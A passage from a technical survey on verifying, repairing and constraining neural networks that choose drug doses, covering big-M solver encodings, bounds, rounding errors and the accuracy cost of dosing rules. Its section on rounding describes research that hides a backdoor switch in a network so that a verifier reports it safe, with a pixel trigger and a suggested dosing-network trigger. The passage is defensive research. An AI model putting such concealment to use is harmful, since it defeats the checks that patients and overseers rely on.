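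Random testing against the written rule is a sensible first step. Nusrat and Nusrat wrote the protocol as code and compared its decisions with each network's on about 400,000 generated requests. The tests detected every flaw they had planted, but the networks had only eight inputs, and random testing cannot show that no counterexample exists.

### A verified network for antibiotic doses

Some harms build up over several doses. Sosnin and Tsay handle several time steps by linking one copy of the network for each, so the problem grows with every step. Daggitt and colleagues avoid this growth by splitting the proof in two. A network solver proves a property of a single decision, and a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs) shows that any controller with this property keeps the whole system safe indefinitely.

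Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, apply this approach to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Their network has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and sets a dose every 12 hours from concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. If c is the current concentration and d the dose, the network must satisfy

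$$c + \kappa d \le C_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t^*} - e^{-k_a t^*}\right).$$

Here κ is the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose. It depends on how fast the body absorbs the drug (kₐ) and eliminates it (kₑ), the volume it spreads through (V_d), and the time of the peak (t*). In a made-up example, the limit is 20 mg per litre, the patient's concentration is 14, and each 100 mg of the drug adds at most 1, so the network may give up to 600 mg.

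The proof over time proceeds dose by dose. If each dose comes after the previous one has peaked, what remains of the earlier doses can only fall. The new dose adds at most κd, so the total stays below the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

Sirman and colleagues check the inequality with Marabou, a specialised solver for ReLU networks, instead of a MIP solver. The search covers ages 18 to 89, weights of 50 to 100 kg, temperatures of 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, and every concentration up to the limit. To prove "at most", the solver must search for a counterexample with "more than", which Marabou can't express, so they prove the stricter "less than". This stricter condition fails at the limit, where the patient should get nothing but the network's output is always slightly positive. They therefore check the top 1% of concentrations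 separately and require a dose small enough to treat as zero in the proof.

Each run of the solver uses one value of κ. Since doses are never negative, a run with the largest plausible κ would also cover every patient with a smaller κ.

This work demonstrates the method but does not provide a usable dosing system. The training data came from 50 simulated patients, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network doses. A network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass the same check. The model also assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals give vancomycin intravenously for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. The proof assistant accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result.

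### Repairing one layer

When verification finds a counterexample, the developer has to fix the network. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, by Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), presents NNRepLayer, which repairs a network by solving a MIP with some of the weights as variables. They built it for a powered lower-leg prosthesis, so the results come from robotics, but one of the rules they tested has the same if-then form as a dosing rule.

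NNRepLayer changes the weights of one layer. The earlier layers are fixed, so the inputs to that layer are known numbers for each sampled input, and the weighted sums are linear in the unknown weights. If two successive layers could change, the problem would contain products of unknowns and would be much harder. The hidden units from the repaired layer onwards get big-M encodings, with a separate copy for each sample, and the rule is a constraint on the output at each sample. The objective is

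$$\min \; \sum_n (y_n - t_n)^2 + \Delta,$$

where yₙ is the network's output for sample n, tₙ is the original training target, and Δ is the largest change to any weight. Some targets may themselves break the rule. The developer doesn't have to correct them, because the constraint takes priority over the objective.

Such a repair guarantees the rule only at the sampled inputs, as the one-unit dosing network shows. Suppose the only violation on record is an 80-year-old who weighs 90 kg and gets 31 mg, and the repair may change only the constant. The smallest change that meets the cap lowers the constant from 20 to 19. This patient now gets 30 mg, but an 80-year-old who weighs 100 kg still gets 34 mg, which is above the cap.

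The developer can extend the guarantee by running a verifier after each repair. In this example, the verifier could return the 100 kg patient as a counterexample. With that patient added to the samples, the next repair lowers the constant to 15, and the verifier proves that no counterexample remains in the ranges. This repair also lowers the dose for a 40-year-old who weighs 70 kg from 43 mg to 38 mg, even though the rule doesn't apply to that patient. NNRepLayer keeps the training targets in the objective to limit this kind of side effect.

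### What NNRepLayer achieved on a prosthesis

Majd and colleagues recorded one able-bodied person walking and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units to predict the ankle angle from leg sensors. The if-then rule prohibited ankle angles between 1 and 3 degrees when the thigh angle was between −2 and −0.5 degrees. They repaired the network with 150 samples and tested it on another 2,000.

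They compared NNRepLayer with fine-tuning, which continues training on the violating samples, and with retraining from scratch. Both alternatives needed hand-corrected targets. The figures are averages over 50 runs:

| Method | Violating test samples fixed | New violations | Average change in output | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 93% | 0.11% | 0.35 | 480 s |
| Fine-tuning | 72% | 0.27% | 0.70 | 18 s |
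| Retraining | 76% | 0.12% | 0.31 | 180 s |

Majd and colleagues continued fine-tuning and retraining until every violating repair sample obeyed the rule, so the methods differ in how well the repair carries over to new samples. None of them guarantees that it will, and NNRepLayer left 7% of the violating test samples unfixed.

NNRepLayer's advantage was also specific to the if-then rule. For a limit on how fast the ankle angle may change, NNRepLayer and retraining each fixed 98% of violations. For a rule that the angle stay within a fixed range, all three methods fixed between 97% and 99%.

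Two other repair methods failed on the if-then rule. Changing only the output layer gave no feasible solution. REASSURE, which adds local corrections to the network's output, could not handle the rule. On the rate limit, REASSURE fixed 19% of violations but caused new ones in 85% of the test samples that had been safe.

The same person then walked for ten minutes on the prosthesis, which was attached through an adapter. The network's outputs stayed within the angle range and the rate limit, including for movements far from the repair samples. Majd and colleagues did not test the if-then rule on the device.

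In *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023), Majd and colleagues tested the loop with a verifier. They prove that if the loop ends, the rule holds throughout the region the verifier searches, but they don't prove that it will end. They used only the fixed angle range in the test and searched only the neighbourhoods of known violating samples. With a radius of 0.5, every neighbourhood was safe after one repair. With a radius of 1, 88% were safe after the second repair and all were safe after the third.

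Solving time is a serious limit. For a network with 256 units per layer and 1,000 samples, the solver was stopped after 10 hours, and the best solution it had found fixed every violation. Repairing fewer units can shorten the solving time. On a layer of 64 units, a full repair took six hours and reached an objective of 40.29, while a repair of ten well-chosen units took 30 minutes and reached 42.99. Some random choices of ten units had no feasible repair.

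Fine-tuning may work better with more data than Majd and colleagues used. Nusrat and Nusrat fine-tuned their faulty radiotherapy networks on 200,000 requests, labelled automatically from the protocol, and repaired every network, but fine-tuning changed nearly all the parameters. Developers can likewise use a written dosing rule to generate as many examples of forbidden doses as they want, though the rule doesn't identify the best permitted dose.

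Nusrat and Nusrat also gave the protocol and the raw weights to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, without any data or tools. It identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, usually by changing three parameters. But unless pressed for an answer, it cleared only two of five healthy networks, and they conclude that the method can't yet certify a network. A developer could use a MIP solver to check such a repair.

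### Training the whole network as a MIP

The prescriptive networks of Patil and colleagues have no separate repair step, because a MIP solver chooses all the weights during training. Their hidden units output 0 or 1 instead of max(0, z). For a unit with unknown weights αⱼ and constant β, the output h for one patient satisfies

$$\sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \beta \le M h, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j x_j + \beta \ge \epsilon - (M+\epsilon)(1-h),$$

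where ε is a small positive number. When h = 1, the weighted sum must be at least ε, and when h = 0, it must be at most zero.

The 0-1 outputs let the solver train all the layers together. The next layer multiplies h by another unknown weight α, and the product v = αh has an exact linear form:

$$-Mh \le v \le Mh, \qquad \alpha - M(1-h) \le v \le \alpha + M(1-h).$$

If h = 0, v must be 0, and if h = 1, v must equal α. The same method would not work for a ReLU unit because it can output any non-negative number.

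Each patient also has one 0-1 output per treatment, and a constraint makes these add up to 1. Patil and colleagues imposed no dosing rules, but a modeller could easily add one by setting the output for Low to 0 for every training patient with a BMI above 30. The modeller could also limit how many patients get High, as with the trees of Subramanian and colleagues.

Such a rule would be guaranteed only for the training patients and for new patients who activate the same hidden units as a training patient the rule covers. Even the requirement of one treatment per patient has this weakness, since a new combination of active hidden units could produce no treatment or two. With three hidden units there are only eight combinations, so a modeller could check them all. Constraints on the weights themselves hold for every patient. For example, fixing the weights on insurance type at zero would ensure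 that the policy never uses it.

Patil and colleagues tested their networks on 291 women at risk of high blood pressure after giving birth. The policy chose whether to prescribe blood-pressure medication and when to discharge the patient. Each network had one hidden layer of 3 or 10 units, and the solver had a one-hour time limit. They estimate that the best policy would lower peak systolic pressure by 5.47 mm Hg on average compared with the doctors' decisions.

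This figure is estimated from records, and the policy behind it is hard to believe. The network with ten hidden units gave nobody medication and discharged everyone within three days. Medication may look harmful in the records because sicker patients are more likely to get it. A rule requiring medication above a certain pressure would have excluded this policy.

The method suits only small datasets and shallow networks, because every hidden unit needs a separate 0-1 variable for each training patient. The warfarin training set contains 70% of the 3,398 patients, so a layer of ten units needs about 23,800 of these variables. After an hour, the average gap between the best solution found and the solver's bound on the optimum was 74.6% with three units and 92.78% with ten. Patil and colleagues prove that their policies approach the best possible one as the data grow, but the proof assumes the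 solver finds the optimum.

### Comparison with an external filter

A hospital could leave the weights alone and check each recommendation before it reaches the patient. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026), Gross describes this as post-shielding, in which a filter lets permitted actions through and replaces forbidden ones with safe alternatives.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which patients |
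|---|---|---|
| Verification | The network never breaks the rule | Everyone within the stated ranges |
| NNRepLayer | The repaired network follows the rule | The sampled patients |
| NNRepLayer with a verifier | The same, if the loop ends | Everyone in the region searched |
| Training as a MIP | The network follows the rule | The training patients |
| External filter | No forbidden dose gets through | Everyone whose relevant features are known |

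For a simple cap on a dose, the filter is the better choice. It needs no solver, works with any kind of network, and stays valid after the hospital retrains the network, whereas a proof applies only to the weights for which it was computed. Verification is still useful for finding out in advance which patients would trigger the filter, and for networks that must run on devices where nobody can add one.

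A filter could replace the network solver in the vancomycin example. The proof over time holds for any controller that satisfies c + κd ≤ C_safe, so a program could cap each dose at (C_safe − c)/κ. The filtered network would have the same guarantee without a search through its 192 hidden units.

Filters can't detect a policy that chooses permitted doses for bad reasons. Gross trained a sepsis policy in a simulation built from about 17,000 patient records. Gross then calculated the policy's exact survival probability in the simulation, and it was the highest any policy could achieve. But further analysis showed that the policy relied mainly on the doses the patient had already received, not on how the patient's condition was changing. Gross warns that such a policy could fail on patients unlike those in the records, even if every dose it recommends is permitted.

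## How the size of M affects blocking, solving time and rounding errors

An M that is too small fails to block a forbidden dose or wrongly blocks a permitted one. In a solver, an M that is too large slows the search and can turn tiny rounding errors into dose errors of whole milligrams. A large M causes far fewer problems in the output penalty, because the penalty needs only an addition and a comparison.

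### When M is too small

An output penalty works only if M exceeds the amount by which the forbidden treatment's output falls below the lowest output of any permitted treatment. P-ReLU's M of 1,000 is ample for warfarin, where the recorded outcomes are 0 and 1, but it could be too small for a network that predicts the cost of care in dollars. If a patient's predicted cost is $4,000 with the forbidden treatment and $6,500 with the best permitted one, the penalty raises the forbidden treatment's output to $5,000, and the network still prescribes it. For a patient whose predicted costs are $4,000 and $4,700, the same penalty works.

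An M that is too small makes the solver exclude doses that no rule forbids. In the network whose best dose was 40 mg, the first hidden unit computes 40 − d, which is at most 40. If the modeller enters 20 as the upper bound, the inequalities h₁ ≥ 40 − d and h₁ ≤ 20δ₁ exclude every dose below 20 mg. A patient with a cap of 35 mg still gets 35 mg, so nobody notices the error. For a patient with a cap of 15 mg, the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, although 15 mg is allowed. Similarly, if the modeller enters −20 instead of −44 as the lower bound, no patient can get more than 60 mg.

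When the solver is choosing a dose, a false "infeasible" is at least visible because the patient gets no dose, but in a search for counterexamples it is mistaken for a proof that the network is safe.

### Computing valid bounds

For a rule about doses, the smallest valid M follows from the dose range, as the 63 in the interaction rule did. For hidden units, the modeller has to work out the pre-activation bounds layer by layer. The cheapest method is interval arithmetic, for which Tsay gives the formulas

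$$U = \sum_{w_k>0} w_k u_k + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k l_k + b, \qquad L = \sum_{w_k>0} w_k l_k + \sum_{w_k<0} w_k u_k + b.$$

Here lₖ and uₖ are the limits on the unit's k-th input, wₖ is the weight on that input and b is the unit's constant. The upper bound U pairs each positive weight with its input's upper limit and each negative weight with the lower limit. The lower bound L does the opposite. Before moving to the next layer, the program replaces negative limits with zero, as the ReLU would.

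For the two units of the 40 mg network, these formulas give the bounds used earlier: −44 and 40 for z₁ = 40 − d, and −40 and 44 for z₂ = d − 40. The outputs h₁ and h₂ therefore lie between 0 and 40 and between 0 and 44. Suppose the next layer has a unit with z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 50. This unit is always off, because h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so their sum is at most 44 and z₃ is at most −6. But interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent, so it puts z₃ between −50 and 34, and the unit seems to need a 0-1 variable.

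The calculation takes about as much compute as one forward pass, but the bounds get looser with depth. Tsay shows that the width of a unit's interval is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. If a unit has 25 inputs with weights of 0.2 or −0.2, its interval can be five times as wide as theirs. After three such layers, the intervals can be 125 times as wide as those of the original inputs.

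A solver can find tighter bounds by solving two small optimisation problems per unit, one for the lowest z that the earlier layers allow and one for the highest. Solving these as full MIPs gives exact bounds, while solving only the relaxations is much quicker and gives looser but still valid bounds. In the example, the relaxation already gives a maximum of 44 for h₁ + h₂, which proves that the unit in the next layer is always off.

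*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes how MIPVerify, a program that verifies networks with a MIP solver, computes bounds. It starts with interval arithmetic, improves the bounds with relaxations, and then runs the full MIPs but stops them early. After an early stop, M has to come from the bound the solver has proved, because the best value it has found so far may be too small.

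For the output penalty, Sun and Tsiourvas suggest setting M to the difference between an upper bound on the network's largest output and a lower bound on its smallest. They get a simple upper bound by running a forward pass with every weight and feature set to its largest possible absolute value, and they get the lower bound in a similar way.

Their two-feature network shows how loose this bound is. The largest weight is 2, the features are at most 1, and the largest constant is 0.5, so each hidden unit gives at most 4.5 and each output is at most 18. With a lower bound of −18, M is 36. Interval arithmetic with the actual weights shows that the output for treatment 0 is at most 3 and the output for treatment 1 is at least −1.5. The difference, 4.5, is the value that M must exceed in this network.

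An M of 36 does no harm here, but the simple bound grows exponentially with depth. Suppose a plain network has 40 features between −3 and 3, five hidden layers of 100 units, and weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Ignoring constants, the values in the first hidden layer are at most 60. Each later layer, including the output, multiplies this bound by 50, so M comes to about 37.5 billion.

Sun and Tsiourvas set M to 1,000 for warfarin and report that it "worked well without issues". A program can compute the interval bounds of the trained network to confirm that this M is large enough.

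### Why a loose M slows the solver

In the relaxation, a hidden unit's switch δ can be a fraction, so the unit's output can be as high as

$$h_{\max} = \frac{U(z-L)}{U-L}.$$

For a unit with bounds of −44 and 40, an input of 0 should give an output of 0. The relaxation allows an output of up to 40 × 44/84, or 20.95, when δ is about 0.52. With bounds of −1,000 and 1,000, it allows an output of up to 500.

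This slack matters when a high output would improve the objective. In the earlier example of a solver exploiting a prediction error, the network had a third unit, max(0, d − 60), with a weight of −6. The lowest harm that network predicts is −12, at 84 mg. The lowest harm in the relaxation is −68.6 with the correct bounds of −60 and 24 for the third unit, and −2,940 with bounds of ±1,000.

Suppose the solver has already found the 84 mg dose. It can stop once it has shown that no other dose has a predicted harm below −12, but −68.6 and −2,940 are both too low to prove this. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases, δ₃ = 0 and δ₃ = 1. One split is enough here because only one unit has slack that lowers the objective. In a larger network, hundreds of units may have such slack, and each split removes it from just one of them. With tight bounds, the remaining slack may be small enough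 after a few splits for the solver to discard a case. With loose bounds, the solver has to keep splitting, and every further level can double the number of cases, so twenty levels can produce more than a million.

Applying the dosing rule before calculating the bounds can tighten them. With a cap of 35 mg, the first unit's input lies between 5 and 40, the second's between −40 and −5, and the third's between −60 and −25. The first unit is always on and the other two are always off, so no 0-1 variables remain. The relaxation then gives the right answer at once, a harm of 10 at 35 mg. If the modeller calculates the bounds for the full range of doses and adds the cap afterwards, the relaxation gives −50. Solvers tighten some bounds automatically, but Gurobi warns that they may lack information the modeller has.

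Sosnin and Tsay measured how much tighter bounds save. They trained 100 small networks to control a simulated system, each with six layers of ten units, and asked how far the system could move in a given direction over four time steps. The solver had an hour for each problem:

| How they computed the bounds | Time for the bounds | Solving time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.03 s | 996 s | 76 |
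| Relaxations | 9.4 s | 423 s | 86 |
| Relaxations with a tighter encoding | 85 s | 272 s | 96 |
| Full MIPs | 1,126 s | 5.7 s | 100 |

The solving times are averages over the problems that the solver finished with every kind of bounds, so they leave out the hardest ones. For a single question, relaxations with the tighter encoding were quickest overall, at 357 seconds. The exact bounds took far longer to compute, but they can be reused for other questions about the same network, and they save time overall from the fourth question onwards.

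Depth made a large difference. With one layer of 60 units, interval arithmetic was enough to solve all 100 problems in about a minute each. Over several time steps, the exact bounds shrank because the networks steered the system back to its target, while every other method's bounds grew exponentially. A check on one dose of warfarin is closer to the single-layer case, but loose bounds would probably make a check on a week of repeated doses very slow.

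### Training a network that is easier to solve

Training can also produce tighter bounds. Tsay adds one of three penalties to the training loss. The first penalises the width of the pre-activation bounds, and so the size of the M values. The second pushes units towards being always on or always off. The third penalises the gap between the network's true output and the value the relaxation allows, which requires solving a linear programme for at least one training example at each step.

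In the hardest test, a network with five layers of 50 units learned a bumpy mathematical function with five inputs, and the solver had to find its minimum. These are average results for the weakest penalties:

| Penalty | Units with a 0-1 variable | Cases examined | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | over 468,000 | over 1,800 s |
| Large weights | 204 | 241,319 | 1,042 s |
| Wide bounds | 94 | 2,089 | 3.8 s |
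| Relaxation gap | 250 | 10,110 | 20.5 s |
| Wide bounds and relaxation gap | 88 | 155 | 0.5 s |

The second row shows a standard penalty that many developers already use to prevent overfitting, and it helped much less. The penalty on the relaxation gap left all 250 units with a 0-1 variable, so the solver still had to split the problem into many cases. Combining it with the penalty on bound widths dealt with both problems.

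The penalties lengthen training, and strong ones make the network less accurate. On simpler functions with two inputs, the combined penalty made training take about 6 to 10 times as long. At its weakest setting, it reduced the test error to between 47% and 89% of the usual level. At a setting 100 times as strong, it raised the test error to between 9.5 and 43 times the usual level. Tsay does not claim that a weak penalty improves accuracy in general. The training sets contained at least 100,000 exact samples, whereas the warfarin data cover 4,416 patients whose outcomes are much harder to predict. A hospital would have to measure the loss of accuracy on its own data.

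### How a large M lets a forbidden dose through

Solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they accept a 0-1 variable that is only very close to 0 or 1. Gurobi's default tolerance is 10⁻⁵, which means that 0.99999 counts as 1. In the interaction rule, d ≤ 21 + M(1 − b), that small difference is multiplied by M:

| M | Cap on warfarin at b = 0.99999 |
|---|---|
| 63 | 21.00063 mg |
| 1,000 | 21.01 mg |
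| 1,000,000 | 31 mg |

A solver can easily arrive at such a value. Suppose the lowest predicted harm comes from drug B with 30 mg of warfarin. With M = 1,000,000, the relaxation allows this pair at b = 0.999991. The solver treats this value as 1 and does not split the problem further. If the hospital's software rounds b before storing it, it will record a prescription for drug B with 30 mg of warfarin, which is 9 mg above the cap.

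Rounding errors can also let a hidden unit produce output when it should be off. In Gurobi's example, the constraint x ≤ 1,000,000y lets x reach 9.999 when y should be zero, whereas a coefficient of 1,000 allows only 0.01. With an M of 1,000,000, a hidden unit could likewise output almost 10. If its weight were −6, this would lower the predicted harm by almost 60 points, and the solver could choose a dose for a benefit that the network does not predict.

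A stricter tolerance reduces the leak but can't remove it. According to Gurobi's *IntFeasTol*, the smallest setting is 10⁻⁹, at which an M of 1,000,000 leaks only 0.001 mg, but very strict settings may slow the solver considerably. AIMMS, which makes a modelling package that runs Gurobi, adds in *GUROBI MIP Integrality* that the solver may then wrongly report that a problem is infeasible. Gurobi's *IntegralityFocus* describes an option, off by default, that makes the solver try harder to find exact whole numbers.

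Units also matter, because Gurobi allows constraints to be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ whatever the units. This is negligible for doses in milligrams, but for doses in kilograms it would be a whole milligram, so a cap of 21 mg would admit 22 mg.

Very large coefficients can also affect a solver in less predictable ways. Gurobi gives the example of a linear programme that its solver solves in 0.03 seconds. Randomly rescaling the variables should not change the best objective value, but with factors of up to 10⁷, the solver needed about 16 times as many steps and warned that its solution violated the constraints. With factors of up to 10⁸, it reported that the problem was "infeasible or unbounded". Gurobi recommends keeping coefficients between 0.001 and 1,000,000. Replacing one large M with a chain of constraints that each multiply by 10 does not help, because the violations allowed in each constraint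 multiply along the chain.

### Rounding in the output penalty

Neural networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which stores about seven significant digits. Near 1,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so P-ReLU's penalty causes little rounding error in the outputs. Near 100 million, they are 8 apart. If the rules forbid every treatment and M is 100 million, predicted outcomes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 all round to 100,000,000 when M is added. The network then typically picks the treatment that comes first in the list. With the simple bound of 37.5 billion, neighbouring numbers would be 4,096 apart.

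This rounding is harmless as long as at least one treatment is permitted, because the program adds M only to the forbidden outputs and the permitted ones keep their full precision. If a program instead added M to every output and then subtracted it from the permitted ones, an M of 100 million would turn every permitted output into zero, making those treatments indistinguishable. The mask of Huang and Ontañón uses a number of this size safely because it replaces only the forbidden scores.

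### When rounding defeats a verifier

Zombori and colleagues used the same effect to make MIPVerify give a wrong answer. They built a small network in which one unit adds a huge number ω, subtracts ω, and then adds 1. In that order, the result is 1. If a computer adds the 1 before it subtracts ω, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. This happens in 64-bit arithmetic once ω exceeds 2⁵³, or about 9 quadrillion. The deployed network adds the 1 last, but a MIP solver rearranges its calculations in ways that users can't control.

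The network's output depended entirely on that 1, so the verifier's results were completely different from the deployed network's. Zombori and colleagues tried 500 versions of the network, each with 17 values of ω. MIPVerify reported "infeasible" every time even though a counterexample existed, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

Anyone who inspected the weights would notice a number that large, so Zombori and colleagues spread it over 20 or 50 extra layers, where no single weight stood out. With the disguised network, all three solvers still gave wrong answers in at least 92% of cases at the smallest ω, and in every case at larger ones. Zombori and colleagues also built the same mechanism into an image classifier as a backdoor, triggered by a slightly bright pixel in the top left corner. In a dosing network, a dishonest supplier could use an unusual combination of test results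 as the trigger. Making very small random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

These networks were built to deceive, but Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found that ordinary trained networks are vulnerable too. They developed an efficient way to search for inputs on which such a network violates a property that a complete verifier has reported as proven. A complete verifier always gives the right answer in exact arithmetic.

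For an honestly built dosing network, a safety margin should cover most of this risk. To show that no patient over 80 gets more than 30 mg, the developer can search for doses of 29.9 mg or more. If the solver finds none, a rounding error would have to exceed 0.1 mg to cause a violation, which is unlikely in a small network with moderate weights. A margin does not protect against a hidden switch, because the switch can change the dose by any amount.

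The proof also applies to the network as the solver models it, which may differ from the network the hospital runs. Moving the network to a different processor, for example, may change the order in which it adds numbers, and therefore its rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues argue that verification should cover the exact calculation the deployed network performs, which makes the problem much harder.

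### Alternatives to M

Gurobi says that indicator constraints may give more accurate solutions than a large M but often take longer to solve. They are a good choice for a few dosing rules whose valid M is unavoidably large. For a network with hundreds of units, the extra time could be a serious problem.

Special ordered sets are another way to encode a ReLU unit without M. The unit's input becomes a weighted average of three points, L, 0 and U, and only two neighbouring points may have positive weights. The output is the same weighted average of 0, 0 and U. With bounds of −44 and 40, an input of 20 is halfway between 0 and 40, so the output is also 20. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of this kind to verify networks. The modeller still has to know L and U, and the relaxation is no better.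 It drops the rule that the points must be neighbours, so an input of 0 can be a mixture of −44 and 40, and the output can again be as high as 20.95.

The convex-hull formulation has a tighter relaxation than big-M. Take a unit that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. At the inputs (1, 0) the output should be 0. The big-M relaxation allows outputs up to 0.5 because it depends only on the sum of the inputs. The convex-hull formulation handles the inputs separately and allows only 0. However, it adds variables and constraints for each input of every unit, which can make the problem so large that it takes longer to solve. Partitioned formulations compromise by splitting the inputs into a few groups. Sosnin and Tsay used one with four groups as the tighter encoding in their comparison. For a unit whose only input is the dose, big-M with exact bounds is already as tight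 as the convex hull.

For output penalties, infinity can replace M if the program writes it directly into the forbidden outputs instead of multiplying it by the rule's switch. P-ReLU needs plus infinity, while a network that picks the highest score needs minus infinity. No predicted advantage can overcome an infinite penalty, so there is no need to calculate how large the penalty must be. The program still has to detect patients for whom every treatment is forbidden. Solvers need finite coefficients, so infinity can't replace M in a solver.

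Modellers sometimes use M to rank two goals, for example by minimising the predicted harm plus M times the number of broken rules. Gurobi advises against this when M is large, because it makes an accurate solution harder to find. Its software can instead minimise the number of broken rules first, then minimise predicted harm among the solutions with that number of broken rules.

A few lines of code can check the final dose against the written rules, whatever the encoding. This check would catch the 30 mg prescribed with drug B, and any forbidden dose chosen because an output penalty is too small. Running the network again at the chosen dose would also expose leaking hidden units, because its prediction would differ from the solver's. If the check fails because of a leak, the program can fix b at its rounded value of 1 and solve again. The cap is then 21 mg for any M.

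The check can't detect that a solver's M is too small, because the solver still returns a permitted dose, even though another permitted dose would be better. One sign of this error is that a constraint still limits the dose when it should be switched off. For example, with M = 50 in the interaction rule, some patients who don't take drug B would get exactly 71 mg. A simple test is to solve the problem again with M doubled. If the predicted harm falls noticeably, the original M was probably too small.

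### A procedure for choosing M

1. Avoid M where possible. If the patient's features are known, turn the rule into a plain limit on the dose, or remove the forbidden treatments from the list.
2. For an output penalty that can't use infinity, compute interval bounds on the outputs of the trained network. Choose an M somewhat larger than the highest permitted output minus the lowest forbidden one. In 32-bit arithmetic, keep the penalised outputs below about 16,000, where neighbouring numbers are less than 0.001 apart.
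3. For a solver, write down the range of every dose and feature in sensible units, and apply the known dosing limits before computing any other bounds.
4. Give each constraint its own M, equal to the smallest valid value. Use interval arithmetic for the hidden units, and remove the 0-1 variable from every unit that is always on or always off.
5. Multiply each dosing rule's M by the solver's integrality tolerance. At the default of 10⁻⁵, an M of 50,000 can leak 0.5 mg. If the result is large enough to matter clinically, tighten the bounds or use an indicator constraint.
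6. If solving takes too long, tighten the hidden units' bounds with relaxations. Full MIPs are worth the time mainly for deep networks that the solver will use repeatedly.
7. Test the model with doses that are known to be permitted, including the highest and lowest. If the solver rejects one of them, a bound is wrong.
8. Check every dose with separate code before it reaches a patient, and return no dose if the check fails.

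## How much accuracy a rule costs

Sun and Tsiourvas measured how one dosing rule affected accuracy on the warfarin data. A small network was 64.48% accurate without the rule and 64.33% accurate with it. The difference of 0.15 percentage points is too small to distinguish from chance, and other rules could reduce accuracy far more or even improve it. The effect depends on how many doses the rule changes and on how often the forbidden dose was right compared with its replacement.

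### The warfarin experiment

The experiment used the 4,416 patients whose correct dose group is on file, with the simulated past in which doctors prescribed according to BMI. The network had one layer of five hidden units. Sun and Tsiourvas kept only one weight per unit so that they could print the policy as a small tree. They then trained a network with the same setup and the rule that patients with a BMI above 30 must get Medium or High, using M = 1,000. These scores put the two results in context:

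| Policy | Prescription accuracy |
|---|---|
| Medium for everyone | about 54% |
| Five-unit network with the BMI rule | 64.33% |
| Five-unit network without the rule | 64.48% |
| Regress and compare, with linear regression | 66.68% |
| Five-layer network without the rule | 68.27% |
| Best classifier given every correct dose | 69.11% |

The bottom row shows logistic regression, the best of five classifiers that Sun and Tsiourvas trained using every training patient's correct dose group. Ordinary hospital records don't contain that information, so 69% is a practical ceiling for a policy that uses these features.

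Sun and Tsiourvas do not list a score for prescribing Medium to everyone, but several sources put it near 54%. The consortium found that 46.2% of patients needed Low or High, which implies a score of 53.8%, and *Online Learning and Decision-Making under Generalized Linear Model with High-Dimensional Data* (2018) reports 54%. Two of the rival methods that Sun and Tsiourvas tested had the same score (54.87%) and the same spread, probably because both prescribed Medium to everyone.

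The score is sensitive to the cut-offs. Xiao (2019), in *Online Learning to Estimate Warfarin Dose with Contextual Linear Bandits*, got 61.58% for the same policy on 4,386 patients. Xiao counted doses of exactly 21 mg and 49 mg a week as Medium, whereas Sun and Tsiourvas counted 21 mg as Low and 49 mg as High. These doses are 3 mg and 7 mg a day, so many patients probably take exactly one or the other.

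The five-unit network scores about 10 points higher than assigning Medium to everyone, and adding the rule reduces that advantage by about 1.5%. Making the network small enough to read lowers the score much more. The five-unit network scores 3.79 points lower than the five-layer one, which is 25 times the reduction from the rule.

### What a gap of 0.15 points can show

0.15 percentage points is about seven patients if Sun and Tsiourvas scored all 4,416, or two if they scored only a 30% test set.

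Neither figure comes with a measure of spread. For the five-layer network, the standard deviation over ten runs was 0.76 points. If the small network varies as much, the difference between two independent ten-run averages has a standard error of 0.34 points, more than twice the gap between the two figures.

The two figures may not cover the same runs. Sun and Tsiourvas call 64.48% a mean, but they give 64.33% as the accuracy of "the resulting tree", and a tree comes from a single trained network. With a standard deviation of 0.76 points, about 42% of single runs would fall at least 0.15 points below the mean even if no rule were imposed.

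The result still makes an accuracy loss of several points unlikely for this rule and this network. Sun and Tsiourvas tried only one rule and did not test it on the five-layer network, so the result is weak evidence about other rules or that network. The five-layer network might lose more accuracy if it is better at finding the obese patients who need a Low dose, or less if it already rarely gives obese patients that dose.

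### Working out the cost of a rule

Let p be the share of patients to whom a rule applies, and let a be the policy's accuracy among them without the rule. If c is its accuracy among everyone else, its overall accuracy is pa + (1 − p)c. Suppose the rule changes a to a′ and leaves all other patients' doses alone. The second term then cancels, and

$$\text{loss} = p\,(a - a').$$

If a rule applies to 30% of patients and accuracy among them drops by half a point, the overall loss is 0.15 points.

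Many patients to whom a rule applies already get a permitted dose, so it is often easier to count only the doses that the rule changes. Let q be the share of all patients whose dose changes. Among them, let f be the share for whom the forbidden dose was right and g the share for whom the replacement is right. The loss is then

$$q\,(f - g),$$

which can never exceed q. A hospital can therefore put an upper limit on the loss before it knows any correct doses, by counting how often the rule would override the policy.

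Here are three rules with invented figures, each for 4,416 patients:

| Rule | Doses changed | Old dose right | New dose right | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Low dose above a BMI of 30 | 220 | 100 | 93 | −0.16 points |
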